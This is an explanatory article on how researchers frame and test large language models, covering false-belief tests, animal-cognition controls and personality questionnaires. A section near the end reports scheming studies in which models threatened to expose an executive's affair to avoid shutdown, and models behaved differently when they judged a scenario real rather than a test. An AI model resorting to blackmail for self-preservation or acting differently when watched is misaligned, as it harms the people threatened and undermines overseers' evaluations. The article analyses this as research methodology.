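# Studying large language models as individual minds, as groups of people or as physical systems

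## What a language model is and what researchers take it to be

A large language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Psychologists, sociologists, linguists, philosophers and physicists now study them alongside computer scientists, but disagree about what they are studying. Some treat a model as a single mind. Others treat it as something that plays characters, a population of respondents, an echo of its training text, a tool that passes on culture, or a physical system.

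A construal is a researcher's decision about what sort of thing to treat a model as when studying it. The researcher need not believe that the model really is that sort of thing. For example, a researcher can give a model a children's reasoning test without thinking that it is a child or even has a mind. The construal still shapes the study because it determines what the researcher counts as one case and which results would be surprising.

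### How a model comes to produce answers

Training starts with a large amount of text, including web pages, books and transcripts of videos. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes one training step in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). The network receives a sequence with the last word missing, such as "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" and "apocalypse" very low ones. A separate program, the optimizer, then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

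The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. If that token is "deserved" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If an adjustment to the network raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. Training repeats such adjustments over an enormous number of tokens, which lowers the average loss. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text but has no consistent manner of its own.

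A language model puts out probabilities, not sentences. To get a sentence, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network on the longer text and draws again. This is sampling, and it is why one prompt can yield different answers on different occasions. A setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is. The network computes a raw score *z* for each token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities by the rule

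p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the draw follows the network's own probabilities. As T approaches zero the likeliest token comes up every time, and the answers to a repeated prompt become all but identical.

A base model given a question may answer it or produce five more questions, since both are plausible ways for a document to continue. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Mitchell describes it, human workers compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers use those choices for further training. Developers also train the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation, write code and refuse dangerous requests. Many recent models have learned to write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text the reasoning trace. All of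 this training changes the model's weights, and so its probabilities. Anyone who tests an assistant is therefore testing the combined effect of the training text and what the developer rewarded.

### Weights, model, persona and instance

Experimenters have to distinguish between a language model's weights, the model itself, its instances and its personas, which everyday talk about "what ChatGPT thinks" runs together. The weights are a fixed list of numbers. The model is the function that those weights and the network's architecture define, which takes in text and outputs probabilities. An instance is one running conversation or task. A persona is a character, such as the helpful assistant, whose traits the output displays. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, add that a persona must be stable enough to recognise again elsewhere. One model can run many instances at once, and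 a user who gets round the assistant's training can change the persona during a single instance.

An instance is also not a particular machine. Successive turns of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. The essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares an instance to an online shopping cart, which a customer can fill and come back to even though no single computer holds it.

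Philosophers disagree about which of these candidates would be the mind, if there were one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. He rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract object, does not change as a conversation goes on, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no single description fits it. Jonathan Birch calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion because he finds that only the transcript and the same weights carry over from one token to the next.

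Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by counting the links between a model's predictions and its earlier processing. When a transformer, the usual type of network, processes a token, it stores intermediate results that later predictions draw on. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at token 101 draws on these results through 64,000 links (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, across 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. So a good deal more than the transcript passes forward. Whether it amounts to psychological continuity is much less clear, and Birch's view keeps some support, because the same model can rebuild practically all of those results by rereading the transcript, as Beckmann and Butlin point out.

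The dispute affects even researchers with no interest in machine minds. An experimenter can put each item of a questionnaire to a new instance by opening a new conversation each time, or put all the items to one instance in a single conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

### Looking inside the network

As a network processes a text, each layer produces numbers, called activations, that researchers can record. A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a basketball player or a rude tone. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find out what information a layer holds, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads one kind of information off the activations. In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues trained probes on successive layers of BERT,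 a language model from 2018. According to Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (2023), their probes could recover a word's part of speech from the early layers, while working out what a pronoun referred to relied more on later ones. A successful probe shows that a layer holds the information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test for this by steering, which is changing the activations along a chosen direction and watching whether the behaviour changes too.

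### Six construals

Researchers' construals of language models grew out of metaphors. Mitchell's Science column *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024) treats the variety of these metaphors as a sign of how deeply the field disagrees. Her February interview on the podcast Many Minds (2026) covered seven: the stochastic parrot, the blurry JPEG, the role player, the crowd, the cultural technology, the alien intelligence and the mirror. Some of these are mostly rhetoric, but others have become ways of designing studies. Six construals cover most of the research.

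Researchers who treat a language model as an individual mind give it the tests that psychologists give to adults, children and animals. The cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield calls language models "strange new minds" and applies a duck test, by which a thing that behaves in every way like a thinker probably is one. Mitchell, who reviewed his book for the TLS (2025), was not persuaded, because people readily project understanding onto anything fluent.

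**Player of characters.** The pseudonymous writer Janus and, separately, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a base model is more like a simulator than an agent. It can play a physician or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt, and Shanahan describes models as playing "a whole distribution of characters" at once. Samuel Marks and colleagues revised the idea in 2026, proposing that post-training keeps the model's range of characters but makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default.

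Some computational social scientists treat a model as a population, sampling many answers from it and analyzing them as if they came from many people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) objects that the values models express cluster far too tightly to represent a human society, and attributes this to safety rules and alignment training.

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase "**stochastic parrot**" in 2021 for a system that strings words together by their statistics, without reference to meaning. Bender also distrusts mental vocabulary, including the term "artificial intelligence." Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the term as marketing from its first use, in the funding proposal for a 1956 summer project.

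Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans class language models with writing, print and libraries as **cultural technologies**. Shalizi (2025) describes the models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

Researchers who study how networks change during training often treat a model as a physical system, without referring to beliefs, characters or respondents. They measure how quantities such as the loss vary with the size of the network or the length of training, much as a physicist would measure a material. Trott's comparison of a model with a giant equation illustrates this view, though he thinks the numbers explain little on their own.

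Few researchers hold one construal permanently, and Mitchell treats "intelligent agents" and "cultural technologies" as positions on a spectrum. Still, the contrast matters. As she notes in the TLS, people say that language models know more than any living person, though it would be odd to say this of the Library of Congress. In The Yale Review she argues that the agent metaphor makes it seem natural to give a model an IQ test or a personality questionnaire, which few people would think of giving to a library. The metaphor also affects court cases. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it with a person reading textbooks.

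There is experimental evidence that framing changes what the general public concludes about language models, not only how they talk about them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) used videos that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion framing affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. For researchers, the case rests mainly on examples. In *The Emergence of Social Science of Large Language Models*, Jia and Zhao (2025) sorted 270 studies by the similarity of their texts. The largest group, 111 studies, dealt with models as social minds, while 99 dealt with societies of interacting models and 60 with how people interact with models. But Jia and Zhao had already removed pure engineering papers and studies that used a model only as a tool, so their count cannot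 show how common it is across all research to treat models as minds.

### Four questions of method

A researcher who treats a language model as an individual mind, a group of people or a physical system has also answered four questions, often without noticing: what counts as one subject, what to compare it with, which variation is noise, and what would count as evidence. The usual answers are roughly as follows.

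| Construal | One subject | Compared with | Noise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mind | The model, or one instance | A person, child or animal on the same test | Scatter between repeated answers | Success on tests that rule out shortcuts |
| Player of characters | A persona | Other personas of the same model | Lapses out of character | Traits that recur in unrelated situations |
| Population | One sampled answer | A human survey sample | Sampling error in the totals; the spread itself is data | A match between the two distributions |
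| Stochastic parrot | The model together with its training text | Word frequencies, simpler statistical models | Fluency | Failure where the training text is thin |
| Cultural technology | The model together with its users | Libraries, print, search engines | The appearance of a personality | What information gets through, and what gets lost |
| Physical system | One network or training run | Networks of other sizes | Differences between random starting points | Regular curves, and predictions from them |

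Suppose a researcher asks a model the same yes-or-no question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, and the model answers "yes" seventy times.

If the researcher treats the model as an individual mind, she has measured one subject a hundred times and found it undecided but leaning towards yes. She might next test whether it keeps to its answer under pressure.

If the researcher treats the model as a group of people, she has a hundred respondents, 70 per cent of whom said yes. The thirty who said no are part of the finding, and a national poll with a similar split would be evidence that the model resembles the public. She can report a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but it covers only the variation she would expect from sampling this model again with the same prompt. Collecting a thousand responses would reduce the margin to about three points without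 making the model any more like the public.

A third researcher sees a function that takes one input and returns 0.7. To him, the hundred conversations were a slow way to estimate a number that he could have read off the network in one run, provided that the developer gives access to the probabilities. He can also point to the effect of temperature. If the seventy "yes" answers came from a temperature of 1 and only "yes" and "no" were possible, then lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to about 0.84, and raising it to 2 lowers the probability to about 0.60. Near zero, all hundred answers are "yes". None of this changes the network's weights or scores. Researchers who describe an undecided mind must therefore explain how a setting outside the network could make it decide, while those who describe a majority must explain why the minority disappears near zero. They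 can reply that 1 is the natural setting because training fits the probabilities at that value.

The figure of seventy is consistent with each of these readings, but further tests can distinguish them. If the prompt didn't specify who was speaking, the researcher can ask again, naming a different character each time. If one character says yes nearly every time and another nearly never, the original seventy came from a mix of characters rather than one character's hesitation. If she suspects that the model is repeating its training text, she can put the same question in words that hardly anyone has written before and check whether the figure is still about seventy.

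### Stances, levels, and two kinds of study

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on its material and the laws of nature. The design stance relies on the assumption that it will do what it is for, as people assume of an alarm clock. The intentional stance involves treating it as a rational agent and predicting what it will do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's best-known case is the chess computer, whose moves an opponent can predict by supposing that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. The intentional stance is justified only if it predicts well, so claims about a model's beliefs can be tested against its behavior. The stance also returns us to the question of what has the beliefs. Chalmers objects that a model's behavior varies too much for any one description. If he is right,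 the intentional stance fails for the model as a whole, but it may still work for an instance or a persona.

David Marr, who studied vision, separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers which representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers what physically carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds numbers by following a procedure on decimal digits, which either cogs or electronics can carry out. A language model predicts the next token by steps that are largely unknown, which chips carry out as arithmetic. The statement that a model is "only matrix multiplication" is therefore true at the implementation level, but it doesn't explain what algorithm the model uses.

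Trott makes a more practical division, between what he calls behaviourist and internalist study. Behaviourist study works from inputs and outputs, as cognitive psychology does, and internalist study works from activations, as neuroscience works from the brain. He regards the two as compatible and sees only a rough likeness to Marr's levels. His case for needing both starts from the fact that anyone with the weights can calculate a language model's response to any particular prompt and still be unable to say how the model will treat a whole class of prompts. An explanation therefore has to be simpler than the full calculation. A researcher might use behavioural tests to find where an ability fails and then examine the network's internals to find out why.

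*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the order matters more than Trott allows, at least for beliefs and desires. It says a search for such states should begin with what a system does in its environment, because current tools for reading a network's internals cannot reliably identify them on their own.

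## False-belief stories and scheming tests: the model tested like a child or an animal

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Since the 1980s psychologists have tested children for it with short stories about a character who has missed something, and researchers now give language models the same stories. One model takes the place of one child, and the researcher marks its answers right or wrong. A model's right answer is harder to interpret than a child's because the model's training text probably contains the classic stories and articles that explain them.

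### A bag of popcorn with the wrong label

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Michal Kosinski (2023) gave eleven models false-belief stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam reads the label and does not look inside. The models had to say what she thinks is in the bag.

The right answer is "chocolate". To give it, a child has to separate what is in the bag from what Sam has reason to believe, and three-year-olds tend to say "popcorn". Psychologists call this an unexpected-contents task. In the other classic type, unexpected transfer, someone moves an object while a character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it.

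Kosinski had the model continue the story from an unfinished sentence instead of asking his question directly. In the sentence, Sam phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something, and Kosinski took the model's next word as its answer. A second unfinished sentence, in which Sam opens the bag, checked whether the model correctly identified the real contents. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, continued the first sentence with "chocolate" and the second with "popcorn" in all 1,000 samples of each.

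Kosinski also had to rule out shortcuts. The story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, so a model cannot succeed by picking the more frequent word. He ran every story again with the contents and the label swapped. He also added three control stories in which Sam's belief should be true, because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. A model that always repeats the label passes the original story but fails two of these controls. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, to reduce the chance that they had appeared in the models' training data.

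A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly, two for each of eight stories. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, which Kosinski compares with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20 per cent, and smaller and older models solved none.

This scoring makes success by luck very unlikely, since someone guessing between two words would get all sixteen right about once in 65,536 attempts. It also makes modest improvements look like large jumps. If a model's errors are independent and equally likely on every prompt, a model with 75 per cent accuracy on single prompts would solve about 1 per cent of the tasks. It would need about 90 per cent accuracy to solve 20 per cent of them, and about 98 per cent to solve 75 per cent. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, treat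 the sudden jump between models as a sign that developers trained the newer ones for such tasks. They may be right, but the jump is weak evidence of such training, because Kosinski's scoring would produce one even if progress were gradual.

### Small changes to the story

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the first version of Kosinski's paper, in which GPT-3.5 was the best model and seemed to match nine-year-olds. Ullman's paper, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), altered two of the stories so that the usual answer no longer fitted. One was the story of Sam's bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the word GPT-3.5 used to complete a sentence about what the character believes, and the probability of that word.

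| Change to the story | Answer that fits the change | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to say chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam trusts has told her to ignore the label | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | The new container | The old container (94%) |
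| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | The box | The basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | The box | The basket (97%) |
| The sentence is about Mark, who moved the cat himself | The box | The basket (99%) |

The last result is the hardest to excuse, because Mark's belief is as easy to work out as John's. Ullman suspects that GPT-3.5 had learned from many such stories that a character looks where the object isn't, and applied this pattern to everyone in the story.

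*Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, partly defends the models by pointing out that they learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag, so they may fail to infer that Sam can see the popcorn. But Ullman's story states that the bag is transparent "so you can see what is inside", and several of his other changes, such as making Sam unable to read the label, can be understood without any experience of seeing.

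Kosinski's answer, which appears in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), was that Ullman had picked only two of the 40 tasks. Ullman had already argued against judging by averages. If a machine gets a hundred multiplications like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should report a 99 per cent success rate at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised answers and never learned the procedure. This is a good argument against any claim that a model has a general ability, but it would be stronger if Ullman had also tried his altered stories on people, who make mistakes too.

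Kosinski then revised his tasks and added the true-belief controls, which lowered the models' scores. GPT-4 got right most of what GPT-3.5 had got wrong. When the cousin told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 continued with "popcorn" in 99.6 per cent of samples. When Sam had looked inside the bag, it did so in 88.5 per cent. In the remaining 11.5 per cent, it had Sam tell her friend about a bag of chocolate, although she had just seen that the bag held popcorn.

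Ullman expected later models to pass. He argued that this would not settle whether models have theory of mind, partly because any published set of alterations can end up in the next model's training text. He also rejected Kosinski's claim that psychologists must either credit a model that passes with theory of mind or stop trusting the tests they give to children. Ullman replied that people judge minds by more than outward behaviour. For example, they ignore "have a nice day" from a recording, but ignoring it from a person would be rude. A researcher can therefore accept the test for children, who learn from far less text, and doubt it for models. This position is consistent, but a sceptic who holds that no pattern of answers could ever count in a model's favour has to name some other evidence that would.

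### Comparisons with adults

Both men compared models with children mainly through older studies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2023), Sean Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3 and a group of adults the same false-belief passages. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than the adults, and its probabilities did not fully account for the adults' pattern of answers. Trott and colleagues were less interested in whether GPT-3 had a mind than in how much of the human ability could come from exposure to language alone. They used GPT-3 as a baseline, and its partial success suggested that some of the ability comes from language and the rest from something else.

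*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) widened the comparison to a battery of tests, with 1,907 human participants. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to the review *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both scored near the maximum on false beliefs, so scores on this test, the easiest in the battery, could no longer distinguish them.

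The exception was the faux pas test. In these stories someone says something hurtful without knowing it, such as insulting a friend's new curtains, and the reader has to recognise that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 did badly, while Meta's LLaMA2 beat the human participants. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, this ranking no longer held. LLaMA2 seemed to have succeeded because it tended to attribute ignorance to everyone, and GPT-4 seemed to have failed because it tended not to commit to a conclusion that it could draw.

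A low total score can also hide a strength. On *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, GPT-4 outperformed people on false-belief stories but scored almost 11 percentage points lower than them overall (75.3 per cent against 86.1). False-belief stories follow a regular plot, which may make them the part of theory of mind where language models have the greatest advantage.

### From stories to games

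In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play two games instead of just reading a story. The models could earn more in both games by anticipating an opponent. In the inspection game, the model played an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a program played the employer and decided whether to inspect. The program tracked the employee's habits and allowed for what the employee expected. The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication.

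GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players in the inspection game and more than they did in rock-paper-scissors. Against more sophisticated programs, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better. The study shows that at least one model could use a record of an opponent's behaviour to choose good moves, which is more than continuing a familiar plot. However, it does not repeat the popcorn story, and its models date from 2025.

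Other results in the study are harder to interpret as theory of mind. Sohail and colleagues told some models to predict the employer's move before making their own. GPT-4.1's average earnings per round rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level, and its predictions were better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Something other than anticipating the employer's moves must have helped it, and a plausible explanation is that it varied its own moves more. Without the extra instruction, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, and across all groups, including the human one, more frequent switching between moves tended to go with higher earnings.

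The study has 2,099 language-model participants and 251 human ones, but the 2,099 are instances of four models running on the same few prompts, which again raises the question of what counts as one subject. The instances varied so little that Sohail and colleagues could interpret the link between players' strategies and their earnings only for people. The models also saw a list of the last ten rounds, while the human players had to remember those rounds.

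### Clever Hans and the need for controls

The horse Clever Hans showed animal psychologists that success on a test can be misleading. He became famous in Germany in the early 1900s for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. Some people suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans also answered when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been using small involuntary changes in the questioner's expression to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried.

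The wording of a test can cue a language model in the same way, without the experimenter noticing. Ullman found that GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on whether Sam read the label at the end of the story. In most false-belief stories the label misleads the character, so a model could do well by giving extra weight to a label that comes last.

Mitchell made Clever Hans a central case in her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and wrote the talk up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She took her framing from the developmental psychologist Michael Frank, who compares testing a language model to meeting an alien intelligence and adds that his field already studies one kind of alien, human children. Infants and animals cannot explain their answers, so the people who study them have had to become good at thinking of other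 explanations for their behavior.

One of Mitchell's examples shows how long this can take. In 2007 researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hindering puppet. The first group objected to details of the new puppets. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks that AI researchers do too little replication and follow-up, because the field's conferences tend to dismiss such work as "incremental".

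Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, draw similar lessons from animal research. They ask researchers to design controls as if they wanted to refute their own claim, vary the test materials, study the kinds of error, and separate claims about behaviour from claims about its cause. They also ask for fair tests that don't require a subject to do something it is unsuited to. In one of their examples, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched one they had just seen, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Control trials showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about particular pictures instead of the general rule of matching.

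A draft of the paper applies these principles to transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered simple three-letter questions perfectly. Rane and colleagues then removed, one at a time, things that might have helped the model. Its accuracy was 97 per cent with a list of animals in their true order of size, 92 per cent with random strings of letters in place of animals, and 78 per cent with animals in the reverse of their true order. A model that used only the stated order would have done equally well on all three lists, so GPT-4o was probably also using information about animal sizes from its training text.

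The final version was taken directly from animal research. Rane and colleagues put seven unrelated words in a hidden order. They showed GPT-4o neighbouring pairs and told it after each choice whether it was correct, the equivalent of a pigeon's food reward. After 60 such trials, they tested it on new pairs, such as the second and sixth words. It had learned the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials, but its accuracy on the new pairs was 40 per cent, no better than guessing. Rats and wasps have passed tests of this type. *CheeseBench* (2026) extends the approach to a range of published rodent experiments and gives the models no feedback except a numerical reward.

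### Competence and performance

The 40 per cent has two possible explanations. GPT-4o may lack a general capacity for transitive inference, as Rane and colleagues conclude. Or it may have the capacity but fail to apply it, because nothing in the task indicates that the words form an order. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Jean Piaget concluded that infants under nine months do not know that hidden objects still exist, because they do not search for them. Many later researchers attributed the failure to search to performance, since a young infant may forget the object or be unable to coordinate reaching for it.

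Researchers can make this distinction precise in language models because they can measure some abilities in two ways. For example, they can give a model the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. If "are" is more likely, the model has the grammar right. They can also ask the model which of the two words fits better and read its reply. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared these methods in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). The models' replies were generally less accurate than their probabilities, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

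The model also produces its reply by predicting tokens, but these tokens follow a question about grammar. A model can predict sentences well and still predict answers to questions about them badly, which may explain the mismatch. Mitchell cites a 2024 study by Hu and Frank in which small models' probabilities reflected the relevant grammar, but the models failed when the task made other demands on them.

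Two completions of the same story can imply different beliefs. In the transparent-bag story, Ullman found that GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating with the word "popcorn", at 58 per cent. An earlier version of his paper reported "chocolate" for both, a difference he later traced to an accidental double space in his prompt. A researcher who asks what GPT-3.5 "really" took Sam to believe has to explain why one prompt is a better guide than another, even when the two differ only by a space.

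The distinction is useful, but a defender of the models can abuse it by blaming any failure on performance. To prevent this, a researcher can name the obstacle in advance, remove it and test again, as Strachan and colleagues did with GPT-4 and the faux pas stories. Successes need the same scrutiny. Mitchell's group gave models and people puzzles in which they had to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, apply it and state it in words. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. Three leading models of 2025 did so about 70 per cent of the time, and their other correct grids came with rules that were wrong or relied on incidental features of the puzzle, such as the numbers that stood for the colours.

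### Tests for scheming and blackmail

Safety researchers use the same kind of evidence for a more alarming claim, that models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. The best-known example is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic gave models from several developers, including its own Claude, an ordinary business goal and control of an email account in a fictional company. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Nobody instructed the model to use this information. Several models threatened to expose the affair in most of their runs.

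Anthropic ran controls that varied the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, and found that either could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a companion scenario about leaking documents, models facing neither pressure did not leak. Like Kosinski's true-belief stories, these controls show that the behaviour depends on the feature that is supposed to explain it.

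*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, argues for caution by comparing research on scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield is willing to call language models minds, so he objects only to the standard of evidence. The chimpanzee Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, and admirers took this for a new compound word, but she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could form sentences, studied films of their sessions and concluded that Nim mostly copied his teachers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming, where they say researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely on striking anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for.

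The comparison fits some of this work better than the rest. A single quotation from a reasoning trace in which a model appears to plot is an anecdote, like Washoe's swan. Anthropic improved on this by reporting rates over many runs. But its scenario put the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail, an employee's affair, close together in a short set of emails, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could make blackmail unusually salient. A thriller writer would continue the emails the same way, so the model may have been playing a character from such a story. A further control could make the person having the affair an employee with no say over the shutdown. If the model threatened that employee just as often, the blackmail would look less like an attempt to avoid shutdown.

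A model may also behave well because it picks up signs of a test, a Clever Hans effect in reverse. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. However, Anthropic did not control which it wrote, so the difference does not show that suspecting a test made it behave. To find out, researchers would have to vary only how realistic the scenario looks.

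The distinction between competence and performance is part of the definition of deception, because a false answer is a lie only if the model had the information to give a true one. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes a test designed with this distinction in mind. The model receives facts and rules about invented people and has to decide, by transitive inference, whether one can reach another through a chain of contacts. The right answer follows logically from the prompt, the model can't rely on remembered facts because the people are invented, and the prompt gives it no reason to deceive. A wrong answer could still be a mistake, so to call it deception, a researcher has to show that the same model answers correctly when tested on the same fact in another way.

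People who worry about blackmail reply that an executive who receives the threat is harmed whether the model wanted to survive, imitated a villain or followed a pattern in its training text. A company deciding whether to give a model access to its email needs to know how often such threats occur in conditions like its own, and it can find out without settling what goes on inside the model. Rane and colleagues recommend a vocabulary for such cases. Biologists say that meerkats "functionally" teach their pups by bringing them injured prey, without claiming that a meerkat has any idea what a pup knows. Researchers could speak of functional blackmail in the same way.

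The reply justifies treating the behaviour as dangerous, but the cause matters for predicting where it will occur next and for stopping it. If the arrangement of the emails prompted the threats, the model may behave safely with a differently arranged inbox, and the threats may not appear in a new test scenario. If the model has a stable tendency to protect itself, it will find other means when blackmail is unavailable, and training it not to send threatening emails will remove only one of those means.

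## Personality questionnaires: one respondent or many

A lasting tendency in a language model to protect itself would be what psychologists call a trait, a disposition that shapes behaviour across many situations. Psychologists measure people's traits mainly with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models since GPT-3. A model readily answers them, and its answers produce a profile that looks like a person's. The profile is harder to interpret, because a researcher can treat the model as one respondent or as the source of hundreds of respondents.

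### Giving a model the Big Five inventory

The most widely used questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). The Big Five Inventory consists of short statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable", which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). To test a model, a researcher puts a statement and the scale into a prompt and asks for a number. Some researchers use the number in the reply, while others average the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each one as a token. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, it scores 4.4. The model's extraversion score is its average over all the statements about extraversion.

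Agreeing with some statements, such as that one is reserved, counts against extraversion, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 6 before averaging. A model that answers 5 to both "outgoing" and "reserved" therefore gets a 5 and a 1. Its average of 3 matches that of a moderately sociable person, although its answers contradict each other. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study by Tom Sühr and colleagues in which models similarly agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts.

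*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results of personality tests given to language models. Early models such as GPT-3 scored above the human average on scales for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Later assistants tend to score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which the review attributes to post-training that favours safe and helpful answers. Part of this pattern may arise because models, like people, tend to choose questionnaire answers that make them look good.

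### Three ways to run the test

Researchers who treat the model as one respondent use its default settings and give it no character to play. They count its consistent answers as the signal. If its answers change when they reword a statement, reorder the options or argue with it, they count the change as noise, and a lot of noise weakens the claim that the model has the trait at all. To judge the quality of the questionnaire, they need to test many models and count each as one respondent.

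Another design treats the model as a population. The researcher starts each prompt with a profile, such as a retired nurse who enjoys parties, and counts each profile as a separate respondent. The researcher then studies the differences between profiles and treats lapses from a profile as noise. The results show how wide a range of characters the model can play and how faithfully it plays them. Social scientists use a similar design to match the opinions of real human groups.

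A hybrid design treats the model as a single respondent, again without assigning it a character, but repeats the questionnaire with different wordings and orders of options. The researcher takes the average across versions as the result and uses the spread to see how much the answers depend on wording and order. According to Ye and colleagues, this tests both the model's consistency and whether the questionnaire suits models.

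The same result can count as a success or a failure, depending on the study's design. Suppose a model's extraversion score rises from 2 to 4.5 when the prompt gives it the profile of someone who loves parties. A researcher who treats the model as one respondent would conclude that its personality is unstable, while a researcher who treats it as a population would conclude that it follows the profile well. People also disagree about whether developers should want scores to change this way. Those who want models to have consistent values use profiles as a stress test, while those who want models to represent many viewpoints welcome the variation.

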